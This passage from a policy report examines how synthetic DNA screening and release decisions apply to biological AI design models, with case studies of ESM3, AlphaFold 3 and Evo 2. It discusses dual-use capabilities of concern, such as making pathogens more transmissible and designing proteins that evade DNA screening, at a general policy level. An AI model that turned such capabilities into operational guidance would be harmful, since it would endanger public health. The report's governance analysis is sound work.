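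The penalties fall mainly on DNA buyers. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose funding immediately and become ineligible for federal money for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against the whole institution. Universities therefore have a strong reason to check where their laboratories buy DNA, which gives suppliers that want university customers a strong reason to qualify.

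The policy encourages suppliers to screen all orders but does not cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals, so a supplier that sells only to private customers has much less reason to screen. Kevin Esvelt of MIT hopes that companies will screen private orders anyway. They may, because a supplier that has already paid for a verified system can extend it to those orders at modest extra cost. Drew Endy of Stanford welcomed the change from voluntary to verified screening but doubted that NIST would get enough money to do so much work so quickly. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (Wang, 2026), a Chinese account of reporting by the journal *Science*, gives both men's views and quotes Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins, who was concerned that the policy applies only in the United States.

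### The campaign for a law

The industry was already asking Congress for more when the new policy appeared. On June 4, 2026, the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI) and the Institute for Progress released an open letter calling for mandatory screening and record keeping for nucleic acid synthesis. NSCEB (2026) counted 69 signatories. Quartz (2026) reported that they included the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, as well as Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft AI. Leaders of American companies that make synthetic DNA also signed, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). The letter, which appears in GEN's *Open letter in support of mandatory nucleic acid synthesis screening and recordkeeping*, also calls for screening of the equipment used to make DNA.

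The two industries had different reasons to sign. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* says that screening costs AI developers little because most of the burden falls on DNA suppliers. An AI executive's signature is therefore weak evidence of willingness to accept limits on releasing models. A supplier that already screens would gain from a law that made its competitors pay for screening too. That doesn't make its support less sincere, but Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, lists regulatory capture among the policy challenges. Established companies could help write rules that suit them and burden smaller rivals.

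Republican Tom Cotton introduced the main Senate bill, the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, on January 29, 2026, with Democrat Amy Klobuchar as co-sponsor. The bill would direct the Secretary of Commerce to require gene synthesis providers to screen orders and customers, and would set up a place at NIST to test biosecurity tools, according to Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*. California has considered a similar law. Gammack supports the federal bill but fears that separate state rules would be hard to administer.

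As of December 2026, the United States has a binding policy for federally funded buyers, still in its early phases, but no equivalent duty for the rest of the market. In mid-November NTI urged the sponsors of the Senate bill and a House bill to combine them and aim for enactment early in the next Congress, which begins in January 2027. NTI wants the combined bill to cover every supplier, reseller and maker of benchtop machines that sells to US or foreign customers. It also notes that a future administration could revise the current policy, which rests on executive authority alone.

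The European Union has taken a more direct route with its proposed Biotech Act, which would place screening and reporting duties on certain high-risk products and on benchtop equipment, according to White & Case's *EU Biotech Act*. The European Commission justified the proposal partly by arguing that national screening rules differ or do not exist, so companies compete on unequal terms. This applies Gammack's argument to countries. The proposal would also create a biosecurity advisory group to monitor emerging risks, including those from AI models used in biology, though monitoring risks is much weaker than controlling a model's release.

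National screening laws leave a gap if customers can order from abroad. China has about 34% of the world's DNA synthesis providers, according to ChinaTalk, which wants screening on the agenda of the US-China AI talks. Hopkins suggests that screening could also spread without a treaty, because if foreign suppliers must screen to sell in the large American market, many may screen everywhere.

### Where a model differs from a DNA order

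The comparison with biological design models has a serious limit. DNA is a physical product, so a customer who wants more from a supplier must place another order. The supplier can refuse it, and any improvement in its screening applies to all later orders. Once someone has downloaded a model's open weights, they can keep using them without the developer, who can no longer refuse them access.

A developer that offers a model through an API is in a position similar to a DNA supplier's, because it handles every request. The IGSC's experience with customer checks therefore applies fairly well to these models. It applies much less to open models, because the developer's only comparable opportunity for control is when it decides whether to publish.

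Benchtop synthesizers are a closer parallel to open weights, because they let a laboratory make DNA without sending each order to a company. The new US policy requires these machines to block any job that a verified screening system has not authorized, with limited exceptions for offline use. But Gronvall notes that the policy covers only new machines, and that it lets manufacturers offer to exchange or buy back old ones but does not require it. Still, a manufacturer can take back a machine, which a developer cannot do with published weights.

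Free riding would also do more damage among model developers. A DNA supplier that ignores the IGSC can fill only the orders it receives, whereas one developer that publishes a dangerous model makes it available to everyone. Having 80% of developers in a release consortium would therefore provide much less protection than having 80% of DNA suppliers screen their orders, unless the members had the only models capable enough to worry about.

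The IGSC also had the advantage that governments had already drawn up lists of controlled pathogens, which the companies could use to build their database. Developers of biological design models have no official list of dangerous capabilities, so they would have to agree on which models need checking before agreeing on how to check them.

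## Deciding which models need a check before release

A consortium that tested every biological design model would spend most of its effort on models that pose little danger, so its baseline needs a rule for picking out the riskier ones. Existing proposals base that rule on the computing power used in training, on what the finished model can do, or on what its developers plan to build. Computing power is the easiest to measure but a poor guide to danger. Testing finished models and reviewing developers' plans work best together, because a review before training can identify the models that need tests afterwards.

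### Training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. President Biden's executive order on AI, from October 2023, required developers to report a model to the US government if its training used more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological. Developers could still release these models as they wished. The Trump administration revoked the order in January 2025.

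A compute threshold assumes that models become more capable, and so potentially more dangerous, as developers use more compute. Rivera shows that this assumption is unsafe for biological models, although it has generally held for language models. A threshold does have advantages for a consortium. A laboratory can estimate a model's compute before training begins, two honest people will get roughly the same answer, and nobody has to discuss how someone might misuse the model.

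Google DeepMind used 1.38 x 10^23 operations to train AlphaFold 3, which put the model above the order's threshold. Baker's group used only 2.14 x 10^20 to train RFdiffusion, about 467 times less than the threshold, so the order did not cover it. Yet Rivera thinks that designing new proteins, as RFdiffusion does, could create more hazards than predicting structures, as AlphaFold 3 does.

Lowering the threshold enough to include RFdiffusion would also cover any harmless model trained with as much compute, and it would still miss smaller specialized models. GEMME, a lightweight model that predicts the effects of mutations from a few simple parameters, ranked tenth of 72 models on one part of ProteinGym, a set of public tests that compare predictions with laboratory measurements. It beat some much larger protein language models. This ranking doesn't make GEMME dangerous, but it shows that compute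 is a weak guide to a model's skill at a narrow biological task.

Fine-tuning creates another gap, because a laboratory can considerably change what an open model does while using very little compute of its own.

Training compute might still be useful as a backstop for large, general-purpose biological models, whose abilities are hard to predict. ESM3 and Evo 2 were each trained with more than 10^23 operations. A consortium could treat high compute as one reason to examine a model, provided that low compute never exempted a model from examination.

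### A list of capabilities of concern

*Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models* (Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2025) adapts the US government's 2024 policy on dual-use research of concern into the kind of list that model developers lack. The policy covers life sciences research that someone could directly misapply to threaten public health and safety on a large scale, and it identifies this research by the outcomes an experiment might have. For each outcome, the paper describes the corresponding model capability.

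The policy has two categories. Category 1 contains nine outcomes, including making a pathogen more transmissible or more virulent, widening the range of hosts it can infect, and making it harder to detect or treat. Category 2 covers creating or reconstructing pathogens that could cause a pandemic, and making such pathogens spread more easily among people, cause worse disease or escape immunity. For example, a model that could predict which changes would produce one of these outcomes would have a capability of concern.

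Pannu and colleagues would test for Category 2 capabilities first. A toxin or a pathogen that doesn't spread can harm many people, but only those exposed to it, whereas a pandemic can keep growing. This priority differs from that of ordinary laboratory safety, which focuses on more common, less severe accidents. A consortium with little money that followed it might leave toxin-design models untested for some time.

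They advise against building the tests around a list of named pathogens, even though a list gives everyone a clear rule. Biologists increasingly combine parts from different organisms, so a dangerous trait may appear in something that no list includes. A list can also lead people to assume wrongly that anything absent from it is safe. Lists remain useful for controlling physical samples and exports, where officials have to decide whether to allow the transfer of a particular organism.

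If a consortium borrows its categories from laboratory policy, some university staff will already know them, because many universities have biosafety committees that assess experiments for risk. But in May 2025 an executive order directed that the policy be revised or replaced, and *Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology* (Hanke, Rath and colleagues, 2026) reported that no new version had appeared at the time of writing. A consortium could copy the categories into its own baseline and keep them whatever the government decides.

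When Pannu and colleagues published the list, they considered only one of its example capabilities, the design of viral variants that evade immunity, to be fully realized and scientifically validated. A baseline that used the list would therefore have restricted few models in 2025. Pannu and colleagues would still consider that result useful, because biosecurity experts would learn where they need not worry if they found that most models lack these capabilities.

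### Harmless tests in place of dangerous ones

The categories are too general to serve as tests. A developer can assess a chatbot with a bank of questions, but a biological design model has to be tested on a computational task, and the right task depends on the kind of model. Pannu and colleagues want each capability translated into tests for particular model types. Before training and testing a model, developers would announce the threshold for unacceptable risk and the specific response it would trigger, such as access only through an API. Curtis and colleagues knew of no earlier developer that had set such a threshold in advance.

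The hardest part is finding out whether a design works. Researchers normally make a designed protein or genome and test it in the laboratory, but doing this with a dangerous design could cause the accident the test was meant to prevent. GovAI's *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools* says that designing a new virus with such a tool and then measuring its virulence would probably be too dangerous and too costly.

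The US government has instead asked for "peaceful proxy" evaluations, in which a harmless task stands in for a dangerous one that requires much the same skill. The bacteriophage genomes that researchers generated with Evo and Evo 2 illustrate the idea, although they were not made as a safety test. A laboratory can build these bacterial viruses at far less risk than human viruses. The 16 viable genomes are evidence that a model can help write a complete working virus, and Hanke and colleagues note that the work raised concerns about small viruses with pandemic potential.

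The same case shows how a proxy can mislead. The developers of both models had left viruses that infect humans out of the training data, so success with bacteriophages could exaggerate what the released models can do with human viruses. It might be a better guide to what the models could do after someone had fine-tuned them on the missing data. A consortium would have to decide whether to measure a model's abilities at release or after fine-tuning. It could never fully confirm that a proxy matched the dangerous task without carrying out that task.

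Developers can partly get around this by comparing a model's predictions with published laboratory measurements, without making anything new. A common way to do this is with Spearman's rank correlation. The model ranks a set of mutated proteins from best to worst, researchers rank the same proteins by measured performance, and the correlation shows how well the two rankings agree. It is 1 if they match exactly and near 0 if they are unrelated.

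Rivera considers such measures valuable but hard to translate into risk. A reviewer can't tell from a correlation of 0.5, for instance, whether someone would have to make ten designs or ten thousand to find one that worked. Rivera would prefer tests closer to the "uplift" studies used for chatbots, which compare how well people perform a task with and without the model. Such tests would show whether a biological design model helps a non-expert design something hazardous, or a harmless equivalent.

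Many virologists may not accept purely computational results. In the interview study *Virologist Opinions*, most participants said that laboratory data would be necessary to show that a model could design a novel pathogen, and none suggested that computational results would be enough. Most were also unfamiliar with the methods that AI researchers use to evaluate models, so a consortium couldn't assume that virologists know how to judge its tests. Requiring laboratory data is reasonable for a scientific claim, but a consortium can base a release rule on weaker evidence because withholding a model is reversible.

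GovAI suggests that governments regularly survey the scientific literature for evidence of dangerous capabilities in existing tools. A consortium could also do this cheaply and safely. The survey would come too late for models whose weights are already public, but it could show members which kinds of model to test next.

Members would also need a way to discuss the tests privately. Some companies have declined to publish their biosecurity evaluations because describing a dangerous task in detail can itself be hazardous. Pannu and colleagues propose secure infrastructure for developers to share evaluations with one another and with their governments. Without something like it, each member would have to invent its own tests.

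### Reviewing a project before anyone trains the model

Hanke and colleagues, who include Pannu, propose starting earlier, with a risk-benefit review before the model exists. They argue that a chatbot may unexpectedly acquire weapons knowledge, but developers often build a biological design model for one stated purpose. EVEscape, for example, was built to predict which viral mutations would evade immune responses, so a reviewer who had read the plan would have recognized that capability before training began.

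An early review also gives developers more options. They can exclude hazardous data only if they decide to before training, and they can include the cost of testing or hosting the model in a grant application. A scientist who first hears of a restriction when submitting a paper has already spent the money and may be racing another group to publish.

A model would need a review if its developers can reasonably expect it to have a capability of concern, or if they plan to train it on sensitive pathogen data. In judging the first condition, developers should assume that the project will succeed, much as the 2024 policy asked laboratory scientists to anticipate what an experiment might produce. To identify sensitive data, Hanke and colleagues use a proposed scale of Biosecurity Data Levels, which runs from 0 to 4 according to how much a dataset could contribute to dangerous capabilities. Plans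 to train on any data at level 1 or above would trigger a review.

At a university, the principal investigator would flag the project, and an institutional review board would help assess it. Government and private funders could also require a review when they noticed either condition in a grant application. A company would rely on an ethics board and internal guidelines.

The reviewers would first consider how bad misuse could be:

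- How many capabilities of concern is the model likely to have, how severe are they, and how likely is each?
- Would they work for one pathogen or for many?
- Could someone easily add such a capability by fine-tuning the model?
- How much sensitive data will the developers use, how good is it, and can other people already obtain it?
- Will the model do more than the open models that already exist?
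- How openly do the developers plan to release it, and with what safeguards?

The reviewers would then consider the benefits. Developers would have to describe a clear, near-term public health use, explain how the model would lead to it, and say how long that would take. The reviewers would also ask whether a less dangerous approach could achieve something comparable. This question could be the most useful for a release consortium, because it might lead a laboratory to change its design instead of building a model it then has to restrict.

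The review ends with a combined judgment of risk and benefit, and with recommendations in proportion to the risk. Reviewers could recommend leaving out certain data, restricting access or, in an extreme case, not building the model. They could also agree "if-then" commitments with the developer, which set out in advance what would follow from a later test result. In an example from Hanke and colleagues, a developer promises to offer a model only through managed access if tests show that it can predict viable, high-fitness variants of viruses outside its training data.

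Self-reporting is the main weakness at universities. A principal investigator who flags a project risks delay, extra cost and perhaps trouble with future funding, and so is tempted to decide that no dangerous capability is reasonably foreseeable. The condition on training data leaves less room for judgment because it depends on whether the dataset includes material at level 1 or above. Funders provide another check because they read the proposal themselves, though many lack the expertise to judge it.

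Reviewers may also disagree, as experts already do about laboratory research. Hanke and colleagues recommend standard criteria with worked examples, at least two independent reviewers for each case, and an anonymized registry of past decisions. A consortium would be well placed to run such a registry, and members could use it to check whether reviewers had treated similar models alike. Qualified reviewers will be harder to find, since few people know enough about AI, biosecurity and national security to do the job alone.

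The proposal is still a framework without numerical scores or decision thresholds. Hanke and colleagues want it to begin as a voluntary process and, if it proves useful, become a requirement for models that could cause pandemic-level harm. They suggest that a new body, like the Frontier Model Forum but for biological models, could coordinate the experts who would define the framework's terms. The proposed consortium would closely resemble that body.

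### RAND's scores for existing models

The policy research organization RAND and Britain's Centre for Long-Term Resilience created the Global Risk Index, which rates biological AI tools for their potential for misuse. RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* gives the results for 57 state-of-the-art tools. The assessors placed 13 in the Red group, which indicates high concern, and 15 in the Amber group, which calls for a case-by-case assessment. The other 29 fell into neither group. The misuse ratings in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* appear to be based on the same 57 tools.

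Almost half of these tools would need at least a closer look, but a consortium would probably have to check a much smaller share of all tools, because the assessors deliberately selected advanced models. They began with 1,131 tools in eight categories (Zakaria, 2026, *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools*). If none of the tools they set aside would have scored Red or Amber, the 28 tools with those scores make up about 2.5% of the original group.

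Scores for individual capabilities range from "very low" to "critical", depending partly on which properties of a pathogen a tool could alter. The index also accounts for a tool's maturity and availability. Chan and colleagues likewise base their risk tiers on accessibility and possible consequences as well as capability. They describe the tiers as a guide for governance, not a validated scoring system.

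Including availability makes sense for a government deciding which existing tools to watch, but it makes a release rule circular. A developer who planned to keep a model closed would receive a lower score and might skip the tests, then publish the weights a year later. A consortium could avoid this by scoring every model as if anyone could download it and considering access controls only after seeing the result.

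In 2026 RAND also published *Developing a Risk-Scoring Tool for Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Biological Design*, which is specifically about using AI to modify viruses. Hanke and colleagues list five capabilities that RAND identified: changing a virus's host range, increasing its replication, helping it evade immunity or medical treatment, making it more stable in the environment, and changing how it spreads. They regard RAND's criteria as a proposed first step toward numerical scoring. They also call for case studies, including simulations based on past projects, to test whether early reviews are practical and reduce risk.

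RAND is developing a continuously updated successor to the index, with a calculator for developers. A developer would enter a model's characteristics and release plans and receive a risk estimate and suggested safeguards. RAND does not intend the result to serve as a safety certificate. The calculator could give a small laboratory in a consortium a quick first check, but RAND designed the original index for finished models. Hanke and colleagues point out that nobody has yet explored how well the index's criteria work before a model exists, even though its first recommendation was to use them at that stage.

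### The objection that the threats are undefined

Rivera agrees that capability is a better guide than compute but doubts that experts yet know enough to justify restricting access. A threat model describes who might misuse a tool, what steps they would take and what harm would follow. Rivera finds much less shared understanding of such threats for biological design models than for language models. Without that understanding, developers cannot tell which models deserve restrictions, who should run the controls or which users should qualify. Rivera expects restrictions imposed under these conditions to impede legitimate research more than they improve security.

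Rivera would therefore start with detailed threat modeling. Federal departments with expertise in defense, energy and health, or a new central biosecurity agency, would do this with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and outside experts. They would identify the capabilities that each threat requires, then set thresholds and develop tests. The National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) suggested some capabilities to watch, such as inferring how a pathogen causes disease or reliably generating viral genomes that can replicate, but Rivera thought the subject needed more rigorous analysis.

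Pannu and colleagues, by contrast, cite an earlier National Academies panel that considered it futile to predict exactly how terrorists or hostile states would misuse biology. On this view, a list of capabilities is useful because it doesn't depend on predicting a specific attack. For example, a model's ability to make a virus more transmissible is worth knowing about regardless of who might use it.

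This answers only part of Rivera's objection. Developers can use a list to decide what to measure, but setting a threshold also requires some idea of how much capability is too much. If one in a thousand of a model's designs worked, that rate might be useless to a person with a small laboratory but enough for a group with automated equipment. *From capability uplift to capability governance* makes the related point that no single model determines risk on its own, because risk also depends on data, AI agents, laboratory automation and access to DNA synthesis. The threshold would have to fall as obstacles in those other areas weakened.

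Rivera's argument is strongest against closing access to whole classes of models now. It is weaker against testing and early review, which leave most models open and produce some of the evidence that threat modeling needs. Rivera supports both for a narrowly defined group of federally funded projects once the government has settled the definitions. Rivera therefore disagrees with Hanke and colleagues mainly about whether the definitions or the reviews should come first. They would start with provisional reviews of the highest-risk projects, because developers will keep publishing models while the government writes the definitions.

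A consortium could start by asking biosecurity experts to write threat models for only the few capabilities that could most directly contribute to a pandemic. It would probably still need government help, because some of the relevant intelligence is classified.

### A specimen baseline

The following specimen is an illustration built from the sources above. No organization has adopted it.

1. Before training, the project leader answers two questions in writing. Can the team reasonably expect the model to have a listed capability of concern? Will the training data include sensitive pathogen data? If both answers are no, the team files the form and proceeds without further review.
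2. If either answer is yes, two reviewers from outside the project assess its risks and benefits before training begins. They also review any general-purpose biological model that will use more than 10^23 operations. Low compute exempts no model.
3. The reviewers and the team agree on harmless proxy tests and record which results will require a closed release.
4. After training, the team runs the tests and assesses the model as if anyone could download its weights and fine-tune them.
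5. If a result reaches the agreed threshold, the member keeps the weights closed and offers access only to verified users. If no result does, the member may publish the weights.
6. The member adds an anonymized summary of the decision to a shared registry. Members revise the capabilities, tests and thresholds at least once a year.

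## Three release decisions: ESM3, AlphaFold 3 and Evo 2

Between May 2024 and February 2025, three developers released prominent biological design models with no shared baseline to follow. Google DeepMind at first offered AlphaFold 3 only through a website. EvolutionaryScale published a small version of ESM3 but kept the larger versions on its own servers. The Arc Institute published Evo 2 in full. Each team looked into the risk of misuse first, but the clearest reason any of them gave for keeping a model closed was commercial.

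### A small open ESM3 and larger hosted ones

EvolutionaryScale launched in June 2024, according to Amazon's *EvolutionaryScale launches with ESM3*. ESM3 is a language model that handles a protein's sequence, structure and function together. During training, the developers hid parts of this information and the model learned to fill them in. A scientist can therefore give ESM3 a fragment, such as the few amino acids that carry out an enzyme's reaction, and have it generate a complete protein around it.

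As a demonstration, the company used ESM3 to design a new green fluorescent protein. Fluorescent proteins occur naturally in jellyfish and corals, and biologists use them as research tools. EvolutionaryScale's *ESM3* describes two rounds of laboratory tests with 96 designs each. In the first round, the team found an unusual protein that glowed, but only one-fiftieth as brightly as natural ones. The team had ESM3 continue from that design, and the second round produced a protein about as bright as natural ones, although its sequence was only 58% similar to that of the nearest known fluorescent protein. The new protein is harmless, but the same ability to design a working protein with a very different sequence could help someone hide a toxin from DNA screening.

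The largest version of ESM3 has 98 billion parameters, the numbers that make up a model's weights. EvolutionaryScale published the code and weights of ESM3-open, a version with 1.4 billion parameters, and offered access to larger versions through an API. It planned to choose the first API users based on their potential to advance science or build useful tools. In January 2025 it opened the API to academic and industrial scientists as a free preview for a limited time.

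Even for the open version of ESM3, EvolutionaryScale's *Model Card for esm3-sm-open-v1* requires users to log in and review the terms, which allow only non-commercial use.

EvolutionaryScale did not explain why it kept the larger models behind an API. In its announcement, the company promised to evaluate risks before deploying a model publicly and defended open science, but it did not connect either position to the API. A commercial motive is plausible because the company was new, needed something to sell, and was already developing specialized versions of ESM3 for drug design. A safety motive is also plausible. The company described removing hazardous data only from the open model, so the larger models apparently kept that data, and the API allowed the company to monitor how people used them.

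### What the data exclusion did

Before training ESM3-open, the company removed protein sequences found only in viruses. It also removed proteins from organisms on the Select Agents and Toxins List, which names the pathogens and toxins that the US government controls most tightly. The filter removed about 10.6 million of the billions of sequences available. Users can describe the protein they want with keywords, and the company deleted 9,462 of the 68,103 keywords because they were associated with viruses or toxins.

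To measure the effect, EvolutionaryScale trained a second model on unfiltered data, keeping the size and amount of computing the same. It then compared how well the two models predicted the effects of mutations, using 217 sets of laboratory measurements from ProteinGym, 28 of them on viral proteins. The scores are the rank correlations described earlier, where 1 means perfect agreement with the laboratory ranking. A separate test scored predicted structures from 0 to 1 by how closely they matched known ones.

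| Test | Without exclusion | With exclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Effects of mutations in viral proteins | 0.28 | 0.17 |
| Effects of mutations in other proteins | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Structures of viral proteins | 0.60 | 0.56 |

These results are encouraging for data exclusion, because researchers who don't study viruses lost almost nothing. On viral mutations, the filtered model did no better than a standard table of how readily one amino acid replaces another, which contains no information about any particular virus.

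But the exclusion affected the model's predictions of viral structures much less, perhaps because viral proteins fold by the same physical rules as other proteins. A developer who tested only one of these abilities could misjudge what the exclusion had achieved. Even the unfiltered model was fairly poor at predicting the effects of viral mutations, and an older statistical method did better, so EvolutionaryScale had removed a modest ability from a small model. The comparison does not show what exclusion would do to a much larger model, or how well the 98-billion-parameter version handles viruses.

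Excluding data from training also hinders defensive research. BioNTech and InstaDeep adapted an earlier ESM model to watch for dangerous COVID-19 variants. According to EvolutionaryScale, their system flagged all 16 variants of concern before the World Health Organization designated them. ESM3-open would probably be a worse starting point for such a project.

EvolutionaryScale then gave outside scientists access to ESM3-open and a detailed report on its risk tests. The scientists all agreed that the benefits of release greatly outweighed the risks. Their agreement carries some weight because they could try the model themselves. But the company chose them and, as far as Curtis and colleagues knew, had not decided in advance which result would stop the release.

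Rivera considers data filtering a much less effective safeguard, especially for open-weight models, because others can restore the excluded abilities with further training.

### AlphaFold 3 behind a website

Google DeepMind developed AlphaFold 3 with Isomorphic Labs, a London company launched in 2021 to build on DeepMind's research in biology and drug discovery. They published it in *Nature* on May 8, 2024. AlphaFold 2 predicted the shapes of proteins, and AlphaFold 3 also predicts how proteins fit together with DNA, RNA and small molecules. Most drugs are small molecules, so this made AlphaFold 3 much more valuable commercially.

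DeepMind had released AlphaFold 2 with its source code, but it published neither the code nor the weights of AlphaFold 3. Scientists could use the model for free through a website, but only for non-commercial work. GEN's *AlphaFold 3 angst* reports that the site allowed ten predictions a day at first and later 20. Users also had to pick small molecules from a fixed list, so they could not test a new drug candidate. Isomorphic Labs, meanwhile, was using the model to design drugs in its own projects and with pharmaceutical partners.

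The paper did include pseudocode, a description of the algorithms that a programmer still has to turn into working software. The pseudocode later helped other groups that wanted to rebuild the model.

### The letter to *Nature*

On May 14, ten scientists sent *Nature* a letter of protest. Wankowicz, Beltrao and colleagues complained first about peer review in *AlphaFold3 Transparency and Reproducibility*. One of them, Roland Dunbrack of Fox Chase Cancer Center, had reviewed the AlphaFold 3 paper and repeatedly asked for the code without receiving it. He told GEN that he had warned the editors against publishing without the code, and that they did not show him the revised paper before it appeared.

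The letter also objected that nobody outside the companies could properly check the paper's claims. One central claim was that AlphaFold 3 could predict how proteins bind new drug-like molecules, but the website did not let users make those predictions. Turning the pseudocode into software that performed about as well would take months, and the website's limits would make it hard to confirm that a rebuilt version matched the original. The letter accepted that companies may profit from their inventions, but argued that this amount of disclosure suited an announcement on a company website, not a scientific paper.

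More than 650 scientists had endorsed the letter by May 16, and more than 1,000 by the end of the month. Soon after the first 500 signatures, members of DeepMind's AlphaFold 3 team announced on X that they would release the model, including its weights, for academic use within six months. ASBMB's opinion article *Why AlphaFold3 needs to be open source* pointed out that a post on X did not bind the company and that the details were vague.

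*Nature* defended its decision. Magdalena Skipper, the editor in chief, told Retraction Watch that the journal sometimes accepts papers without openly available code after considering many factors, including the implications for biosecurity (*Nature earns ire over lack of code availability*, 2024). An editorial argued that journals should work with private companies so that the companies' research is peer reviewed at all. Mohammed AlQuraishi of Columbia University, who builds open versions of the AlphaFold models, saw a double standard, since *Nature* expects academics to provide their code.

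### Commercial reasons and safety reasons

DeepMind initially described the website as a balance between giving researchers access and protecting commercial interests, according to Human Progress' *AI protein prediction tool AlphaFold3 is now more open*, which reprints part of a *Nature* news report.

John Jumper, one of the paper's senior authors, reportedly told journalists that the companies had consulted more than 50 experts in biosecurity, bioethics and AI safety. They concluded that the model's potential benefits far outweighed its marginal biosecurity risks. His remarks do not make clear whether the experts were judging the limited website or a full release of the weights. Either way, he was making a safety argument for releasing the model.

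Skipper was describing the journal's general policy, but a reader could easily conclude from her comment that DeepMind had withheld the code because it was dangerous. The scientists who signed the letter had reason to be suspicious when a company with a drug-discovery business withheld a model's code and an editor mentioned biosecurity. If such cases become common, researchers may stop believing developers who do have a serious safety reason.

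DeepMind released the code on November 11, 2024, just within its deadline. Anyone could download it for non-commercial use, but only academic scientists could obtain the weights. Goddard (2024) told colleagues in *AlphaFold 3 source code released today* that applicants had to submit a form and that approval took two to three days.

This arrangement closely resembles supervised sharing, since the developer checks an applicant's affiliation and shares the weights under conditions. However, the conditions that users described protected the companies' market. Requiring non-commercial use keeps competitors away but does little to stop someone who wants to cause harm. DeepMind still showed that a developer can offer weights to academics worldwide through an application process and answer requests within days. A consortium that checked security and intended use would need more time for each request.

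### How soon others caught up

AlQuraishi's group had begun rebuilding AlphaFold 3 from the pseudocode by June 2024, within about a month of publication. The group had already produced OpenFold, a version of AlphaFold 2 that other scientists can retrain.

By mid-2026, biologists had several alternatives to AlphaFold 3. Rosetta Commons' *Biohub releases open source models that utilize evolution* (2026) reports on ESMFold2, an open model from Biohub, a nonprofit research organization started by Priscilla Chan and Mark Zuckerberg. ESMFold2 predicts structures and designs proteins, and in benchmark tests it compared favorably with AlphaFold 3, Chai-1 and Boltz-1. AlphaFold 3's lead over open models therefore lasted at most about two years. Academics willing to fill in a form had to wait only six months for AlphaFold 3's weights.

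Publishing the method probably shortened that lead. A group with a description of the algorithms and access to public data mainly needs time, skill and computing power to build something similar. Withholding weights on safety grounds may therefore delay other groups only for a limited time if the developer publishes everything else. The developer could withhold the description too, but other scientists would then have even less basis for checking its claims.

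The team that built ESM3 also moved toward openness. Biohub recruited the team from EvolutionaryScale, and the team developed ESMFold2. They used it to design small proteins that bind to five disease targets in cancer and immunology, and between 36% and 88% of the designs worked in laboratory tests. Biohub still offers ESM3 through a hosted API, but scientists who cannot get the largest version of ESM3 can now download the newer model.

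### Evo 2 in the open

The Arc Institute, a nonprofit research organization in Palo Alto, began with a smaller model, the first Evo, which it developed with Stanford University and the University of California, Berkeley, and trained on the DNA of bacteria and bacteriophages. Arc Institute's *Evo* describes how the team used the model to design a new CRISPR system, the kind of molecular machine biologists use to edit genes. The team found one that worked after testing only eleven designs.

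Evo 2, developed with the chip company NVIDIA, followed in February 2025. The developers trained it on genomes from all domains of life, including plants, animals and humans. The training data contained about 9 trillion base pairs, the paired chemical letters of DNA, according to the 2026 *Nature* paper on Evo 2, which *The time window before biological AI spreads* (Trump, Groff-Vindman and Cummings, 2026) cites. Evo 2 can generate long DNA sequences and predict whether a mutation is likely to cause disease.

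Arc Institute published almost all of Evo 2. Its *AI can now model and design the genetic code* (2025) lists the weights, the code for training and running the model, and the training data among the released materials. Arc also built a website where people could use Evo 2 without running it themselves.

Evo 2's main safeguard was data exclusion. The 2025 announcement says that the developers left out pathogens that infect humans and other complex organisms. NVIDIA and a later account from Arc describe the exclusion more narrowly, as viruses that infect eukaryotes. Many human pathogens are bacteria, which the narrower description does not cover. A consortium would need to state exactly which organisms a member had excluded, because other scientists will rely on that description to judge the model's risks.

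Arc Institute's *Evo 2*, published when the *Nature* paper appeared, reports that the exclusion worked as intended, making the model worse both at modeling the sequences of human viruses and at making predictions about them. The developers also red-teamed the model, with testers deliberately trying to get harmful results from it. When the testers sought proteins from disease-causing viruses, the sequences Evo 2 generated were "effectively random". Arc still expects future versions to need more safety work as they become more capable.

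The people who advised on safety were part of the project. Tina Hernandez-Boussard, a professor of medicine at Stanford, had investigated the ethics and safety of the first Evo with two colleagues, and she and her laboratory helped with Evo 2. She is an author of the *Nature* paper, as is Jaspreet Pannu, who led the work on capabilities of concern discussed in the previous section. Advisers inside a project can influence it early enough to change the training data, which EvolutionaryScale's late-stage reviewers could not do. But they also benefit from the project's success, so a consortium would want at least one reviewer with no stake in the model.

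Trump and colleagues argue that outsiders cannot judge a model's abilities without knowing its training data, because the missing data weakened Evo 2. They also warn that large collections of DNA from unregulated organisms may contribute to advanced capabilities. If so, a developer could exclude every pathogen on an official list and still train a model that deserves concern.

### Sixteen working bacteriophages

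In April 2025, *Genomic language models could transform medicine but not yet* cautioned that nobody had built any of Evo 2's generated genomes in a laboratory and tested them in living cells. Within a year, researchers had built and tested at least one.

Researchers used the Evo models to design complete genomes for new bacteriophages. They chose ΦX174, a very small virus with only 11 genes that infects the bacterium *E. coli*, as a template and used a version of Evo 2 that they had specialized for this family of phages. Of the 285 designs they tested, 16 multiplied and inhibited the growth of the target bacteria without affecting unrelated strains.

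*Phage Therapy in Plant Disease Management* notes that several of the new phages were fitter than their natural templates and that one packed its DNA with a protein from a distantly related virus. The use of that protein suggests that the model did more than make small changes to ΦX174.

About one design in 18 worked, which is low by engineering standards but impressive for a complete genome, in which all the genes have to function together. This is still far from a general ability to design viruses, because ΦX174 is tiny, the researchers had a natural template, and they could safely build and test hundreds of candidates.

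The experiment also shows how hard it is to test an open model before release. The successful designs came from a specialized version of Evo 2, whose weights had already been public for months. If Arc had tested only the general version before releasing it, the results might have underestimated what skilled users would achieve.

Phages kill bacteria, so doctors might one day use designed phages to treat infections that resist antibiotics. Arc could pursue this work because it had kept phages in the training data and excluded only viruses that infect complex organisms. EvolutionaryScale's filter for ESM3-open covered all viral proteins, including those from phages. If Arc had used an equally broad filter, the phage project would probably have been much harder. Both filters were reasonable precautions, but Arc's narrower one allowed useful and relatively safe research to continue.

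### What closure cost

The table summarizes the three decisions.

| | ESM3 | AlphaFold 3 | Evo 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
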